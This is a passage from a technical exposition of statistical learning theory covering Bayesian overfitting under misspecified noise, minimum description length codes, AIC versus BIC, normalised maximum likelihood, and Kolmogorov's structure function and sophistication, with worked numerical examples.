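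With enough data the learner recovered, but recovery took much longer when it was allowed 100 features instead of 50. When the noise had the same variance everywhere, the learner did equally well with either limit. Its penalty on length was therefore strict enough to keep out 96 useless features only when the assumption of constant variance was right.

The failure also occurred with most of the other priors the researchers tried, and in a Bayesian form of ridge regression that always used all 50 features. One established prior worked well until the researchers increased the share of points at zero. Common criteria for choosing the number of features, including cross-validation, also had severe problems with these data. When the easy points lay near zero instead of exactly on it, the harm was smaller but did not disappear.

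### How an average can beat every hypothesis in the set

The crossover calculation does not predict this failure because it assumes that the posterior within each model has already settled near the best parameter values. Under that assumption, useless slope terms bring no lasting gain (δ is zero), so the penalty should keep them out. But with 50 observations and up to 50 slopes, the posterior is still spread over many different curves, and an average over them can predict quite differently from any one of them.

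Each distribution in the learner's set has the same error variance at every x. Curves drawn from the posterior nearly agree at x = 0, where half the data lie, and disagree elsewhere. Averaging the distributions over the posterior therefore gives a distribution that is narrower at x = 0 than elsewhere. The true distribution is also narrower there, but no single distribution in the set is.

A model's posterior probability depends on the probability it gave each observation after learning from the earlier ones. A high-degree model gives very high probability density to y = 0 at the easy points, which can more than make up for poor predictions at the others. These numbers are invented to show the size of the effect. The noise variance away from zero is 0.05, as in the main experiment, so the best single distribution has a variance of 0.025 everywhere. At zero, the averaged distribution's standard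 deviation is a tenth of the best single distribution's. Elsewhere the two have the same variance, but the averaged distribution's curve is far enough off to add 0.1 to the squared error. The table gives log loss in nats, relative to the best single distribution's loss at an easy point.

| | Points at zero | Other points | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, best single distribution | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
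| Log loss, averaged distribution | −2.30 | 3.00 | 0.35 |
| Squared error, best single distribution | 0 | 0.05 | 0.025 |
| Squared error, averaged distribution | 0 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The averaged distribution reduces log loss by 0.15 nats per observation but triples the squared error. Its advantage in log loss comes entirely from the points at zero, where both distributions predict y correctly and differ only in how concentrated they are.

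Grünwald and van Ommen use the term *hypercompression* when the learner's average encodes the data in fewer bits than the best single distribution in its set. In one run of the main experiment, the saving exceeded 30 nats after about 90 observations. If a distribution drawn from the learner's own prior had generated the data, the chance of the average beating that distribution by K nats or more would be at most e^−K. For 30 nats, that is about one in ten trillion, so such a saving is strong evidence that the learner's assumptions are wrong.

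Averaging remains safe if only code length matters. Barron showed in 1998 that, even if the true source is missing, the average gives a total code length only a little longer than that of the best distribution in the set. In the main experiment, the excess is about (k/2) ln n nats plus a constant, where n is the number of observations and k is the number of parameters in the smallest model that contains the best distribution. That model has four slopes, an intercept and a variance, so k is 6 and the excess at 100 observations is about 14 nats plus the constant.

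This appears to guarantee a small squared error as well, because for any single distribution in the set with variance σ²,

expected log loss = (expected squared error)/(2σ²) + ½ ln(2πσ²).

A single distribution with nearly the best log loss therefore has nearly the best squared error. But the formula does not hold for an average of distributions, so an average with nearly the best log loss need not have nearly the best squared error.

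Grünwald and van Ommen point out that, under hypercompression, a code can be short even though the individual hypotheses with high posterior probability predict badly. This undermines how researchers often interpret minimum description length. They take a short code as evidence that a set of hypotheses has captured the regularity in the data, even if all of the hypotheses are false.

In both the mixture model and the regression, the posterior moves to longer hypotheses because they help the learner assign higher probability to the data. Extra mixture components bring the predicted distribution closer to the truth, which is usually the goal of fitting a mixture. In the regression, the average also improves in log loss, but the estimate of y, which is what the learner wants, gets worse. Whether the extra length does harm can therefore depend on how one scores the predictions. SafeBayes, Grünwald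 and van Ommen's proposed remedy, gives the data less weight in Bayes' rule and largely avoids the damage.

### When does the posterior settle on the best available hypothesis?

Misspecification can delay learning even when there are only two hypotheses. Grünwald and van Ommen consider a learner that believes a coin's chance of heads is either 0.2 or 0.8. If the true chance is 0.6, then 0.8 is the better hypothesis, but after 50 tosses the posterior still has about a 10% chance of not favouring it. If the true chance were 0.8, that probability would be well below one in 10,000. In a large set of hypotheses, slower learning gives more of the bad ones a chance to lead by luck.

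If the coin is fair, the two hypotheses are equally wrong, but the learner rarely stays undecided. Each surplus head adds two bits of evidence for 0.8. After 10,000 tosses, the numbers of heads and tails typically differ by about 100, so the odds favour one hypothesis by around 2^200 to one. A strong posterior preference among false hypotheses therefore doesn't show that the favoured one is better.

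Statisticians have nevertheless proved that a misspecified posterior often settles on the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence from the truth. These results go back at least to Berk in 1966, but they require stronger conditions than the results for a set that contains the truth. In 2013, De Blasi and Walker gave a sufficient condition for independent observations. The posterior eventually concentrates around the best available distribution if, for any chosen tolerance, there is a finite list of distributions such that every member of the learner's set is within that tolerance of one on the list.

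According to Grünwald and van Ommen, the theorem covers their experiments with 50 or 100 features and explains why the learner recovers, but it does not establish how soon. With unlimited features, no finite list is enough, so the theorem does not apply. The experiments suggest that the learner might never recover in that case, because it can always consider models with about as many slopes as observations, however much data it has. Grünwald and van Ommen do not prove this, but Grünwald and Langford had already proved a similar permanent failure in a more artificial classification problem. If the assumption about noise is correct, the posterior converges even with unlimited features.

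Unlike the regression, the mixture model has no best available hypothesis. For any finite mixture, some longer one is closer to the true distribution, so the predicted distribution converges while the number of components keeps growing. The regression does have a best hypothesis, which is short, but the posterior may take a long time to concentrate on it.

Hypercompression can't occur if the set contains every average of its members, because no average can then do better than the best member. A 1999 result by Li suggests that learners with such sets converge under weak conditions if they give the data slightly less than full weight. For the regression, however, the set would have to allow errors that follow any mixture of normal distributions, with any number of components, which Grünwald and van Ommen consider impractical. Such a set would also bring back the problem of the growing number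 of components.

It is unclear how often real data cause failures like the one in the regression. Grünwald and van Ommen call their example "evilly chosen" and expect anyone who looked at the data to notice that half of the points were identical. They know of only one related test on real data, a 2013 master's thesis by Jansen, in which standard Bayesian inference did somewhat better than a modified version on most data sets. But the modified method was a hybrid that also performed poorly on the artificial data, so the thesis is not conclusive evidence on whether less obvious versions of the problem occur in practice.

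## Choosing a hypothesis by total description length

The regression learner overfitted even though Bayes' rule penalized each extra parameter by about ½ ln n nats. The same penalty follows from counting bits and is central to *minimum description length* (MDL). Chris Wallace and David Boulton published an early method of this kind in 1968, for sorting objects into classes, and developed it into minimum message length. Jorma Rissanen coined the term MDL in 1978, in a paper on two-part codes for families of distributions. According to Vitányi and Li, Solomonoff's theory of induction inspired Rissanen, but Wallace's group did not know about it.

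### A rule with one exception

*Hypothesis Identification by Minimum Description Length* uses the example of a table that lists 24 combinations of outlook, temperature, humidity and wind, and whether some event happened under each. A decision tree can summarise the table by testing one condition at a time. A small tree tests the outlook and, on overcast days, the humidity, and gets 23 rows right. A larger tree also tests wind and temperature, and gets all 24 right.

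Encoding the small tree takes 13.6 bits. There are 54 possible combinations of conditions, so identifying the one exception takes another 5.8 bits, for a total of 19.3. The larger tree takes 25.6 bits and has no exceptions. MDL therefore selects the small tree and treats the odd row as noise. The larger tree takes 12 bits more than the small tree alone, so MDL would select it if it accounted for three exceptions instead of one.

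These totals depend on the code. A wasteful code for trees leads to trees that are too small, and a wasteful code for exceptions leads to trees that are too large. The textbook concedes that the choice of code cannot be objective.

Listing exceptions is enough here because the receiver already knows the weather conditions and needs only the outcomes. Vitányi and Li show that listing only exceptions fails when a learner infers the grammar of English from a dictionary. A grammar that allows every string of letters is very short and has no exceptions. The second part of the code must therefore encode the data themselves, which takes many bits under such a grammar.

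### How precisely should a hypothesis state a parameter?

Most statistical hypotheses contain real numbers, which would take infinitely many bits to state exactly. A two-part code has to round them. Suppose a coin is close to fair and the learner states its chance of heads to the nearest multiple of w. This takes about log₂(1/w) bits. If rounding moves the stated value away from the observed proportion by δ, encoding n tosses takes about 2.9nδ² more bits. The average of δ² is w²/12, so the total cost of the parameter is about

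log₂(1/w) + 0.24nw².

For 1,000 tosses, the costs in bits are:

| Spacing w | Stating the value | Extra bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.0 | 15.0 | 17.0 |
| 0.1 | 3.3 | 2.4 | 5.7 |
| 0.055 | 4.2 | 0.7 | 4.9 |
| 0.01 | 6.6 | 0.02 | 6.7 |
| 0.001 | 10.0 | almost none | 10.0 |

The best spacing is √(3/n), or about 0.055. Finer values would mostly record noise, because the proportion of heads in 1,000 tosses typically differs from the coin's true chance of heads by about 0.016. With four times as much data, the best spacing halves and the parameter takes one more bit. The cost of each parameter therefore grows as

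½ log₂ n bits,

and a hypothesis with k parameters costs about (k/2) log₂ n. A cleverer code would not avoid this growth. Rissanen later proved that, for practically all parameter values, no code for the whole family can have a smaller excess on average, apart from terms that grow more slowly.

### Choosing the order of a Markov chain

In a binary Markov chain of order m, the chance of a 1 depends on the m preceding symbols. Those symbols can form 2^m contexts, each with its own parameter. With 1,000 symbols of data, describing each parameter takes ½ log₂ 1,000, or about 5 bits. The parameters therefore take about 5 bits for order 0, which is a coin of fixed bias, about 40 for order 3 and about 1,276 for order 8.

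If the source is a coin, the order-3 model has seven unnecessary parameters. Each improves the fit by about half a nat (0.72 bits) on average, so together they shorten the encoding of the data by about 5 bits but lengthen the description of the model by 35. The order-3 model has the shorter total description only if it shortens the encoding of the data by more than 35 bits, or 0.035 bits per symbol.

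Order 8 cannot give the shortest total description at this sample size, because encoding 1,000 binary symbols never takes more than about 1,000 bits. If order 8 saved 0.1 bits per symbol compared with order 3, its total description would become the shorter of the two at about 17,500 symbols. With fewer symbols, a learner using this rule would choose a shorter hypothesis than the true one.

### AIC and MDL

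The *Akaike information criterion* (AIC) adds a penalty of one nat, or 1.44 bits, per parameter, whatever the sample size. The penalties for orders 0, 3 and 8 are then about 1.4, 11.5 and 369 bits. The penalty comes from estimating how well a fitted hypothesis will predict a new sample of the same size. Compared with the parameter value that predicts best on average, a fitted value does about half a nat better on the old sample and about half a nat worse on the new one, so the total correction is one nat per parameter.

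The MDL charge of ½ log₂ n is also the penalty in the *Bayesian information criterion* (BIC). It makes a large difference to how often a useless parameter gets in:

| | AIC | MDL |
|---|---|---|
| Charge per parameter, 1,000 observations | 1.44 bits | 4.98 bits |
| Chance of admitting a useless parameter, 1,000 observations | 16% | 0.9% |
| Chance of admitting a useless parameter, 1,000,000 observations | 16% | 0.02% |

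But MDL can also leave out a parameter that would help. Suppose modeling a weak but real effect saves 0.002 bits per prediction. Estimating its parameter from n observations adds about 0.72/n bits to each prediction, so including it improves predictions after about 360 observations, which is roughly when AIC begins to include it. MDL typically leaves it out until about 2,500 observations, so between those two sample sizes its hypothesis is too simple to predict as well as it could.

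Grünwald and Roos report that when a learner compares a finite number of models, BIC and the standard MDL codes eventually select the smallest model that contains the true distribution. AIC keeps a fixed chance of selecting a model that is too large, but its predictions can approach the best possible ones faster, by a factor of order log n. AIC is therefore better for prediction when many small effects are real, and MDL is better for identifying which parameters belong in the model. Yang proved in 2005 that no method can fully achieve both aims, even by averaging over models.

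A code called the *switch distribution* comes close. It predicts with the simpler model at first and switches to the more complex one later, averaging over all possible switch times. The complex model therefore isn't penalized for the poor predictions it would have made while its parameters were still uncertain. Grünwald and Roos report that this method finds the right model and loses only a factor of order log log n in predictive accuracy.

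A learner that searches through many candidate parameters needs an additional charge. Suppose it has 1,000 observations and 100 independent features, none of which has any effect. Each has only a 0.9% chance of gaining more than 5 bits by luck, but the chance that at least one does so is 58%. Grünwald and Roos describe a code that also states which features the hypothesis uses. For k out of m features, this takes

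log₂(m + 1) + log₂(number of ways to choose k from m) bits.

Identifying one feature out of 100 adds 6.6 bits to the description length, which reduces the chance of including a useless feature from 58% to about 0.6%. AIC, which doesn't count these bits, would include about 16 of the 100.

### Normalised maximum likelihood

A two-part code for a family of distributions requires the user to choose a grid of parameter values and the codewords for them. It also wastes bits, because it reserves a message for the same data under every value on the grid, and the sender only ever uses the shortest.

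*Normalised maximum likelihood* (NML) avoids both problems by encoding the data in one part. For each possible data string y, it takes the highest probability that any member of the family gives y. These maxima add up to more than 1, so NML divides by their sum:

P_NML(x) = max_θ P_θ(x) / Σ_y max_θ P_θ(y)

For two coin tosses, the highest probability that any coin gives the string is 1 for 00 and 11, and ¼ for 01 and 10. These maxima sum to 2.5, and dividing by that sum gives normalized maximum likelihood (NML) probabilities of 0.4 for 00 and 11, and 0.1 for 01 and 10. The NML code uses log₂ 2.5 (about 1.32) more bits for each string than a code based on the coin that fits that string best. Any other code has a larger excess on at least one string. For 1,000 tosses, the sum is about 40 and the excess is 5.3 bits, close to what a two-part code uses to state one parameter.

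The logarithm of the NML sum measures how many different patterns a family can fit, which depends on more than the number of parameters. Fechner's law and Stevens's law have the same number of parameters, so the penalty of (k/2) log₂ n is the same for both. But the NML sum is larger for Stevens's law because it is more flexible and can fit more patterns well.

The sum in NML is infinite for many common families, including normal distributions with an unknown mean. The user can make it finite by multiplying each likelihood by a weight called a *luckiness function*, but this brings back some of the arbitrariness. Grünwald and Roos stress that a large weight need not express a belief that a hypothesis is true. A learner may favour hypotheses with few features because it hopes they will predict well on small samples, while expecting one with more features to do better on larger samples.

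The probabilities can also depend on how much data the learner plans to collect. Two zeros have a probability of 0.4 if there are two tosses in total, but about 0.397 if a third will follow.

### Prequential coding

*Prequential* coding (from "predictive sequential") doesn't require choosing a sample size in advance. The learner predicts each symbol from an estimate based on the earlier ones, and the code length is the sum of the losses log₂ 1/p, where p is the probability it gave to the symbol that occurred. The learner never encodes the parameter, so the extra code length from not knowing it comes from larger losses early on. Finzi and colleagues estimated epiplexity using the area under a network's loss curve, which measures a similar extra length.

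The estimate must never give a possible symbol zero probability. After m tosses with m₁ ones, a common choice is to predict a 1 with probability

(m₁ + ½)/(m + 1).

This also measures the complexity of order 8 more accurately. Using 5 bits per parameter assumes that all 1,000 symbols help to estimate each one, but with 256 contexts, each occurs only about four times, which justifies only a very rough value for its parameter. If the data are fair coin tosses and the learner applies the formula above separately in each context, order 8 takes about 140 bits more than the tosses themselves, compared with about 5 for order 0. The two-part formula put the difference at over 1,000 bits, even after allowing for the better fit. A learner using either code would reject order 8, but if order 8 were true, the learner would need much more data to accept it with the two-part formula.

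Prequential coding is more sensitive than the other codes to a wrong assumption about noise. For a family with one parameter, Grünwald and Roos give the expected cost of the parameter as

(variance of the data / variance the model expects) · ½ log n.

If the data's variance is four times what the model assumes, the parameter adds about 20 bits instead of 5 to the description length at 1,000 observations. Predicting with a slightly flattened distribution from outside the model family can avoid this increase, but no method that always predicts with a single member of the family can avoid it in general.

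Barron, Rissanen and Yu (1998), in *The Minimum Description Length Principle in Coding and Modeling*, report that NML, mixtures and predictive codes can all reach the same optimal code length, apart from terms that vanish as the data grow. For coin tosses, the predictive code that uses (m₁ + ½)/(m + 1) is exactly the same as a mixture over coins with Jeffreys' prior. *Bayesian Properties of Normalized Maximum Likelihood and its Fast Computation* (2014) gives priors that reproduce NML for coins and depend on the planned number of tosses.

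### When does the shortest description find the true distribution?

In *Minimum complexity density estimation*, Barron and Cover (1991) studied a learner that selects the distribution q giving the shortest two-part description of its observations. The observations are independent draws from one distribution p. The learner has a finite or countably infinite list of candidates, whose code lengths L(q) satisfy the Kraft inequality. If p is on the list, then with probability 1 the learner eventually selects p and never changes its selection after that.

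In the long run, each false candidate q needs about n·D(p‖q) more bits for the data than p does, so its total eventually exceeds p's even if q itself has a shorter description. With infinitely many candidates, though, there might always be another one that fits by luck. By Poland and Hutter's bound, the chance that a given candidate ever matches p's total is at most 2^(L(p) − L(q)). The shares 2^−L(q) add up to at most 1, so the candidates beyond some point on the list together have less than, say, a one in a million chance of ever matching it. That leaves finitely many false candidates, and all of their totals eventually exceed p's.

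The true distribution does not have to be on the list if the candidates can come arbitrarily close to it. Barron and Cover define the *index of resolvability* as

R_n = the minimum over all q of [ L(q)/n + D(p‖q) ].

R_n is the smallest value, among the candidates, of the candidate's length divided by the number of observations n, plus its KL divergence from the true distribution. If one candidate takes 20 bits and has a divergence of 0.05 bits, and another takes 100 bits and has a divergence of 0.01, the shorter one has the smaller sum up to 2,000 observations, and the longer one does after that. If R_n falls to zero, the selected distribution converges to the true one, and the squared error between the square roots of their probabilities shrinks at least as fast as R_n.

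This rate requires a slightly stronger penalty than the Kraft inequality does. The sum of 2^(−αL(q)) must be finite for some α below 1, and multiplying every code length by 1.1 ensures this. The prior 2^−K(q) over all programs fails this condition because it gives too much total weight to long programs.

For independent observations, this result is much more encouraging than the earlier limit on total error, which grew exponentially with the length of the true hypothesis. If a coin's bias takes 10 bits to state, R_n is at most 0.001 bits after 10,000 tosses. But if every candidate differs from the truth by at least some fixed amount, R_n does not approach zero and the theorem no longer guarantees convergence.

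### Does MDL overfit less than Bayesian inference?

Vitányi and Li claim that their analysis gives evidence of why Bayesian inference is prone to overfitting in practice and MDL is not. They analyse *ideal MDL*, which replaces both parts of the code with shortest programs and minimises

K(H) + K(D|H),

where K(D|H) is the length of the shortest program that outputs the data when given the hypothesis.

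This sum alone cannot distinguish a good hypothesis from a useless one. An empty hypothesis has a total of about K(D), because the shortest program for the data then makes up the whole description. A hypothesis that lists the data has the same total, and no hypothesis has a noticeably smaller one.

Vitányi and Li therefore admit only hypotheses for which the data are *typical*, meaning that no program describes them much more briefly than the hypothesis's own code does. Each hypothesis must also be typical of the prior, which is always true if the prior is 2^−K(H). For such hypotheses they prove that

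K(H) + K(D|H) − α ≤ log₂ 1/P(H) + log₂ 1/P(D|H) ≤ K(H) + K(D|H).

Here α is the length of a program for the prior plus the length of a program for the distribution that H assigns to the data. The hypothesis that ideal MDL chooses therefore has at least 2^−α times the posterior probability of the most probable hypothesis.

The theorem thus establishes when the two methods agree, but it guarantees little for long hypotheses. For those, α can be about as large as K(H), so if K(H) is 60 bits, the two methods' choices could differ in posterior probability by a factor of about 2^60.

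The argument about overfitting rests on the requirement that the data be typical of the hypothesis. A polynomial of degree n − 1 can pass exactly through n noisy points from a parabola. But if that polynomial had generated the points with the same kind of errors, they would almost never lie exactly on it. The data are therefore not typical of the polynomial, so ideal MDL excludes it.

That is a sensible reason to reject the polynomial, but it does not favour MDL over Bayesian inference, because the theorem restricts both methods to the same admissible hypotheses. Without that restriction, ideal MDL can do worse than Bayesian inference. Vitányi and Li give the example of a long run of zeros and two hypotheses with equal priors, a fair coin and a biased one. Bayes' rule selects the biased coin, while ideal MDL rates the two equally because a short program prints the zeros under either hypothesis.

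An ordinary two-part code also rejects the polynomial, without any test of typicality. In another of their examples, all but one of n points lie exactly on a parabola, and each number takes d bits. The parabola takes 3d bits, plus 2d for the exceptional point, while the polynomial of degree n − 1 that fits every point takes nd. The parabola therefore gives the shorter description whenever n is greater than 5. A Bayesian learner whose priors match these code lengths computes the same totals and makes the same choice. A learner that gave every polynomial the same prior, however many coefficients it had, might well choose the exact fit, but the error would come from the prior.

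Even a Bayesian learner with no preference for low degrees can avoid overfitting by averaging over the coefficients within each degree, which adds about ½ log₂ n bits per coefficient to the description length. Grünwald and Roos count such averages among the standard MDL codes. The claim that Bayesian inference overfits and MDL does not therefore holds only for Bayesian methods without an adequate penalty for complexity.

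Requiring typical data can also lead to the opposite error. Suppose a coin is almost certainly fair, with a one in a trillion chance that it always gives 0. After 30 zeros, Bayes' rule still favours the fair coin by about 900 to one. A learner that rejects the fair coin because 30 zeros are not typical of it will probably choose the wrong hypothesis. Vitányi and Li acknowledge the problem, saying with "some amount of overstatement" that when data fit a complex true hypothesis perfectly, ideal MDL selects a false simple one.

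### When the true process is missing

If every available hypothesis is wrong, a long enough sample will usually be typical of none of them, and the agreement theorem then does not apply. The guarantee that MDL will find the true distribution does not apply either. In *Suboptimal behaviour of Bayes and MDL in classification under misspecification*, Grünwald and Langford proved that, in one classification problem, both MDL and Bayesian inference remain worse than the best available classifier no matter how much data they receive.

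A simplified example with invented numbers shows how MDL can fail in this way. Suppose 60% of cases are easy and 40% are hard. The best classifier gets every easy case right and misses a quarter of the hard ones, so its error rate is 10%. The learner also has an endless list of other classifiers that get the easy cases right but guess at random on the hard ones, so their error rate on new cases is 20%.

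Like the code for the weather trees, the learner's code treats an error as equally likely in every case. Encoding the best classifier's mistakes then takes 0.469 bits per case. After n cases, of which about 0.4n were hard, one of the first 2^(0.4n) or so random guessers has probably guessed every hard case correctly. Stating its position on the list takes about 0.4 bits per case, and it has no mistakes to encode. Its total description is therefore shorter than the best classifier's, so MDL selects it.

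More data does not help, because the list always contains another lucky guesser. The learner could avoid the mistake if its code could represent the fact that errors occur only in hard cases. Encoding the best classifier's errors would then take about 0.325 bits per case, less than any lucky guesser requires. Without such a code, MDL selects a hypothesis that grows by 0.4 bits per case, stores chance details of the sample and makes twice as many errors on new cases as the best classifier.

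## Where regularity ends and noise begins in a single string

After 1,000 symbols of the noisy pattern, the short hypothesis and the program that stores every flip both total about 534 bits, so a learner needs another way to decide how many of those bits describe regularity and how many describe noise. Andrei Kolmogorov proposed one at a conference in Tallinn in 1973. He left only a short abstract, so Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, rely partly on what his colleagues remembered.

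### The structure function

Kolmogorov's proposal uses finite sets of strings as hypotheses, without probabilities. A set S is a candidate if it contains the observed string x. The learner then describes x with a two-part code. The first part is a program that lists all members of S and then stops, which takes K(S) bits. The second part is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. S plays the same role as a uniform distribution over its members. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that allowing every computable distribution changes their results only by terms of order log n for a string of n bits.

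The *structure function* gives the size of the smallest set available to a learner with α bits for its hypothesis:

h_x(α) = min { log₂|S| : x ∈ S and K(S) ≤ α }

A two-part code for x can be at most a constant shorter than the shortest program for x. The curve of h_x therefore never falls more than a constant below the line K(x) − α, known as the *sufficiency line*.

To draw the curve for the noisy pattern, suppose the pattern repeats a block of 50 random-looking bits and the source has flipped 100 of the string's 1,000 symbols. The learner knows the length of the string. The block takes 50 bits to describe, the instruction to repeat it takes 10, and the exact number of flips takes 10. For now, the learner considers only sets that specify part or all of one particular block.

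| Set of 1,000-bit strings | Bits to state the set | Bits to pick out x | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of them | almost none | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 20 positions of the block fixed, 30 free | 40 | 784 | 824 |
| Whole block fixed, exactly 100 flips | 70 | 464 | 534 |
| Whole block and the flips in the first half fixed | 304 | 230 | 534 |
| Only x | 534 | 0 | 534 |

The curve stays near 1,000 until the learner has about 20 bits, enough to encode the instruction to repeat the block and the number of flips. Each further bit can specify one position of the block, which lowers h_x by about 11 bits because that position occurs 20 times. At 70 bits the block is complete and the curve reaches the sufficiency line. After that, each extra bit records one bit of noise and lowers h_x by only one bit.

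Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that almost any shape of curve occurs for some string, as long as the total α + h_x(α) never rises as α increases. Some curves stay high and then drop suddenly, so one more bit in the hypothesis can make a large difference.

### Which stored noise makes the total longer?

Once the curve has reached the sufficiency line, the learner can store noise without lengthening the total description. If it splits its set in half, it needs one more bit to state which half contains x, but one fewer bit to give the position of x within that half.

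Storing the flips in the first half of the string, 50 of the 100, likewise leaves the total at about 534 bits.

The total does rise if the learner lists 50 flips chosen arbitrarily from the whole string. Listing 50 positions out of 1,000 takes 282 bits. The other 50 flips can be anywhere among the remaining 950 positions, which takes 278 bits. The flips now take 560 bits instead of 464, so the learner has wasted 96. This is

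log₂ C(100, 50) ≈ 96 bits,

where C(100, 50) is the number of ways to choose 50 flips out of 100. Every choice leads to a description of the same string, and the learner has used 96 bits to specify one of them. "The flips in the first half" involves no such choice, because anyone who has x can work out which flips the learner stored.

An identity from Vereshchagin and Vitányi separates the two ways in which a total can be too long. Up to a constant,

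K(S) + log₂|S| − K(x) = K(S|x\*) + δ(x|S).

Here x\* is the shortest program for x, and K(S|x\*) is the number of bits it takes to specify the set for someone who already has x\*. The last term is the *randomness deficiency*,

δ(x|S) = log₂|S| − K(x|S),

which is the number of bits by which a program that is given the set can describe x more briefly than its position in the list does. If it is close to zero, x is a typical member of the set. For the 50 arbitrary flips, the first term is about 96 and the second about zero. For the set with only 20 fixed positions, the first is about zero and the second about 290, because the set misses the regularity in the other 30 positions. Comparing totals therefore penalises arbitrary choices and missed regularities, but it doesn't penalise noise that the learner stores by a simple rule.

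### The shortest adequate hypothesis

The missing rule is to choose the smallest hypothesis that reaches the sufficiency line. A set is *optimal* for x if its total is within a small number of bits, c, of K(x). The shortest program for an optimal set is an *algorithmic sufficient statistic*, and the shortest of these is the *minimal sufficient statistic*. *Algorithmic information theory* (2008) notes that the set containing only x gives a sufficient statistic but not a minimal one. For the noisy pattern, the rule selects the 70-bit hypothesis, leaving the other 464 bits as noise.

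There is also a reason to stop at this point on the curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that where the shortest total drops, all the sets that achieve it contain the same information, up to terms of order log n. Further along, sets with equal totals can differ in the information they contain. For example, one 304-bit hypothesis stores the flips in the first half of the string and another stores those in the second half. Their totals are equal, but they share only the pattern and the number of flips.

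The length of the minimal sufficient statistic is the string's *sophistication*:

soph_c(x) = min { K(S) : x ∈ S and K(S) + log₂|S| ≤ K(x) + c }

*Kolmogorov Last Discovery?* (2023) quotes the original definition of sophistication, which uses a random string to show how sophistication differs from complexity. The string has high complexity but low sophistication, because it has no structure to describe. The noisy pattern has a complexity of 534 bits and, among the sets considered so far, a sophistication of 70 bits. Epiplexity is a related measure with a time limit.

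*Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* (2014) discusses a weaker definition that requires only that x be typical of the set. This definition would also admit the set with 50 arbitrary flips, but that set is large and would not be the minimum.

*Compression, Regularity, Randomness and Emergent Structure* (2025) describes sophistication as the size of the simplest model that captures the structure while avoiding overfitting to noise. However, this definition covers only the observed string x, while overfitting concerns new data. To connect the two, one can turn a set S into a predictor. Its probability that the next symbol is 1 is the fraction of members with a 1 in that position, counting only those that match the data so far. Vereshchagin and Vitányi show that this predictor's total log loss on x is log₂|S|. The loss is therefore 230 bits for the 304-bit hypothesis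 and 464 bits for the 70-bit one. If a learner extends both beyond symbol 1,000, each predicts the pattern with a 10% chance of a flip, so the 304-bit hypothesis's advantage of 234 bits comes entirely from flips that have already happened.

### Sufficient statistics for samples and for single strings

The statistician Ronald Fisher coined the term "sufficient statistic" for a summary that keeps all the relevant information in a sample. For tosses of a coin with unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient, because the order of the tosses gives no further information about the bias. A sufficient summary may still contain more than it needs. For a normal distribution with an unknown mean, the sample average is sufficient. Separate averages for the odd- and even-numbered observations are also sufficient, but not minimal.

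Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, prove that Fisher's concept of sufficiency is closely connected to the algorithmic one. Up to small errors, a summary is sufficient in Fisher's sense if and only if, with high probability, it is sufficient in a version of the algorithmic sense that takes the unknown parameter into account.

Fisher's notion of sufficiency and the algorithmic one can differ for an individual string. If 1,000 tosses give 1010…10, the number of heads is still sufficient in Fisher's sense. But picking this string out from all the strings with 500 heads takes about 995 bits, whereas a program of a few bits plus a constant prints it. So no set defined by the number of heads is optimal for this string. The algorithmic definition captures the alternation because it applies to the string itself, not to an average over possible samples.

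Gács and colleagues also show that a set is optimal exactly when x is typical of it and a program of constant length can compute the set from x\*. Listing 50 arbitrary flips fails the second condition.

### What the best hypothesis of each size achieves

A bounded learner may not have enough memory to reach the sufficiency line. The main theorem of Vereshchagin and Vitányi concerns the best it can do with α bits. Let β_x(α) be the smallest randomness deficiency of x in any set that takes at most α bits to state. Then

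β_x(α) = h_x(α) + α − K(x),

up to terms of order log n in both α and the values. The distance between the curve and the sufficiency line therefore measures how much regularity even the best hypothesis of that size misses. With only a few bits, a learner can do no better than the set of all 1,000-bit strings, and it misses about 466 bits of regularity in the noisy pattern.

The theorem also implies that a learner can find a set that fits x about as well as possible by looking for the shortest total description. This is useful because no algorithm can measure the fit directly. However, a set can fit well without giving the shortest total. For example, adding one unrelated random string of n/2 bits to the set of all n-bit strings leaves a string of n coin tosses typical of the set, but describing the set then takes about n/2 more bits.

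This result holds for every individual string, whether or not the true source is among the hypotheses. It is compatible with Grünwald and Langford's proof that MDL can keep choosing a bad classifier, because their learner had a restricted list of classifiers, while this theorem allows every set that α bits can describe. The theorem also concerns how well a hypothesis fits the observed string, and the bad classifiers fitted the observed cases very well.

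The theorem doesn't remove the need for a rule about size. Every set on the sufficiency line, including the set that contains only x, has a randomness deficiency near zero, so a test of typicality can't detect stored noise either.

### Can a learner find the minimal sufficient statistic?

No algorithm can compute the structure function to any reasonable precision. Vereshchagin and Vitányi also prove that no algorithm can find a minimal sufficient statistic, even approximately, from x and K(x). *Quantifying the Rise and Fall of Complexity in Closed Systems* adds that sophistication is harder to approximate than Kolmogorov complexity, because it requires searching for both a model and a short way to specify x given that model.

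A learner can still approach the curve from above. It runs all programs of up to α bits in parallel and keeps the set with the shortest total description length so far. Its choice eventually stops changing, although it never knows when this has happened. At every stage, the randomness deficiency is at most the current total minus K(x), plus a constant. If the learner switches only when the total falls by more than a certain multiple of log n, each switch also improves the fit, unless the learner has found a shorter program for the same set.

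A practical version of the rule compares only the hypotheses found so far and picks the smallest whose total is close to the best. A learner that has found only 20 positions of the block will count the remaining regularity as noise. It can correct this if it finds the rest.

### How close is close enough?

The result also depends on c, the number of bits by which a total may exceed the minimum. With no allowance, the choice would depend on arbitrary details of the programming language. Storing d bits of noise also takes a few bits to record d, so the totals along the sufficiency line are not exactly equal.

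A large allowance can remove real structure. Leaving one position of the block free shortens the hypothesis by one bit but adds about 11 bits to the rest of the description, so the total rises by about 10 bits. With an allowance of 20 bits, the rule would leave two of the 50 positions free, and the learner would predict them no better than a coin toss would.

With 10,000 symbols, dropping a position would add more than 100 bits to the total, so the same allowance would preserve the whole block. An allowance that stays fixed or grows only with log n, like the c log n used in *Orbits as Strong Models* (2026), therefore does less damage as data accumulate. An allowance of 10 bits lets the learner choose a hypothesis about 1,000 times less probable than the best one. That is reasonable if the difference comes from how the learner encodes noise, but not if the longer hypothesis predicts better.

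The theorems are imprecise for short strings. For 1,000 symbols, log₂ n is about 10, so an error of just 7 log₂ n bits would be as large as the 70-bit hypothesis. Vereshchagin and Vitányi call their results "pristine truths that hold in a platonic world" and offer them as a guide to developing similar results about ordinary statistical models.

### Which sets should the learner allow?

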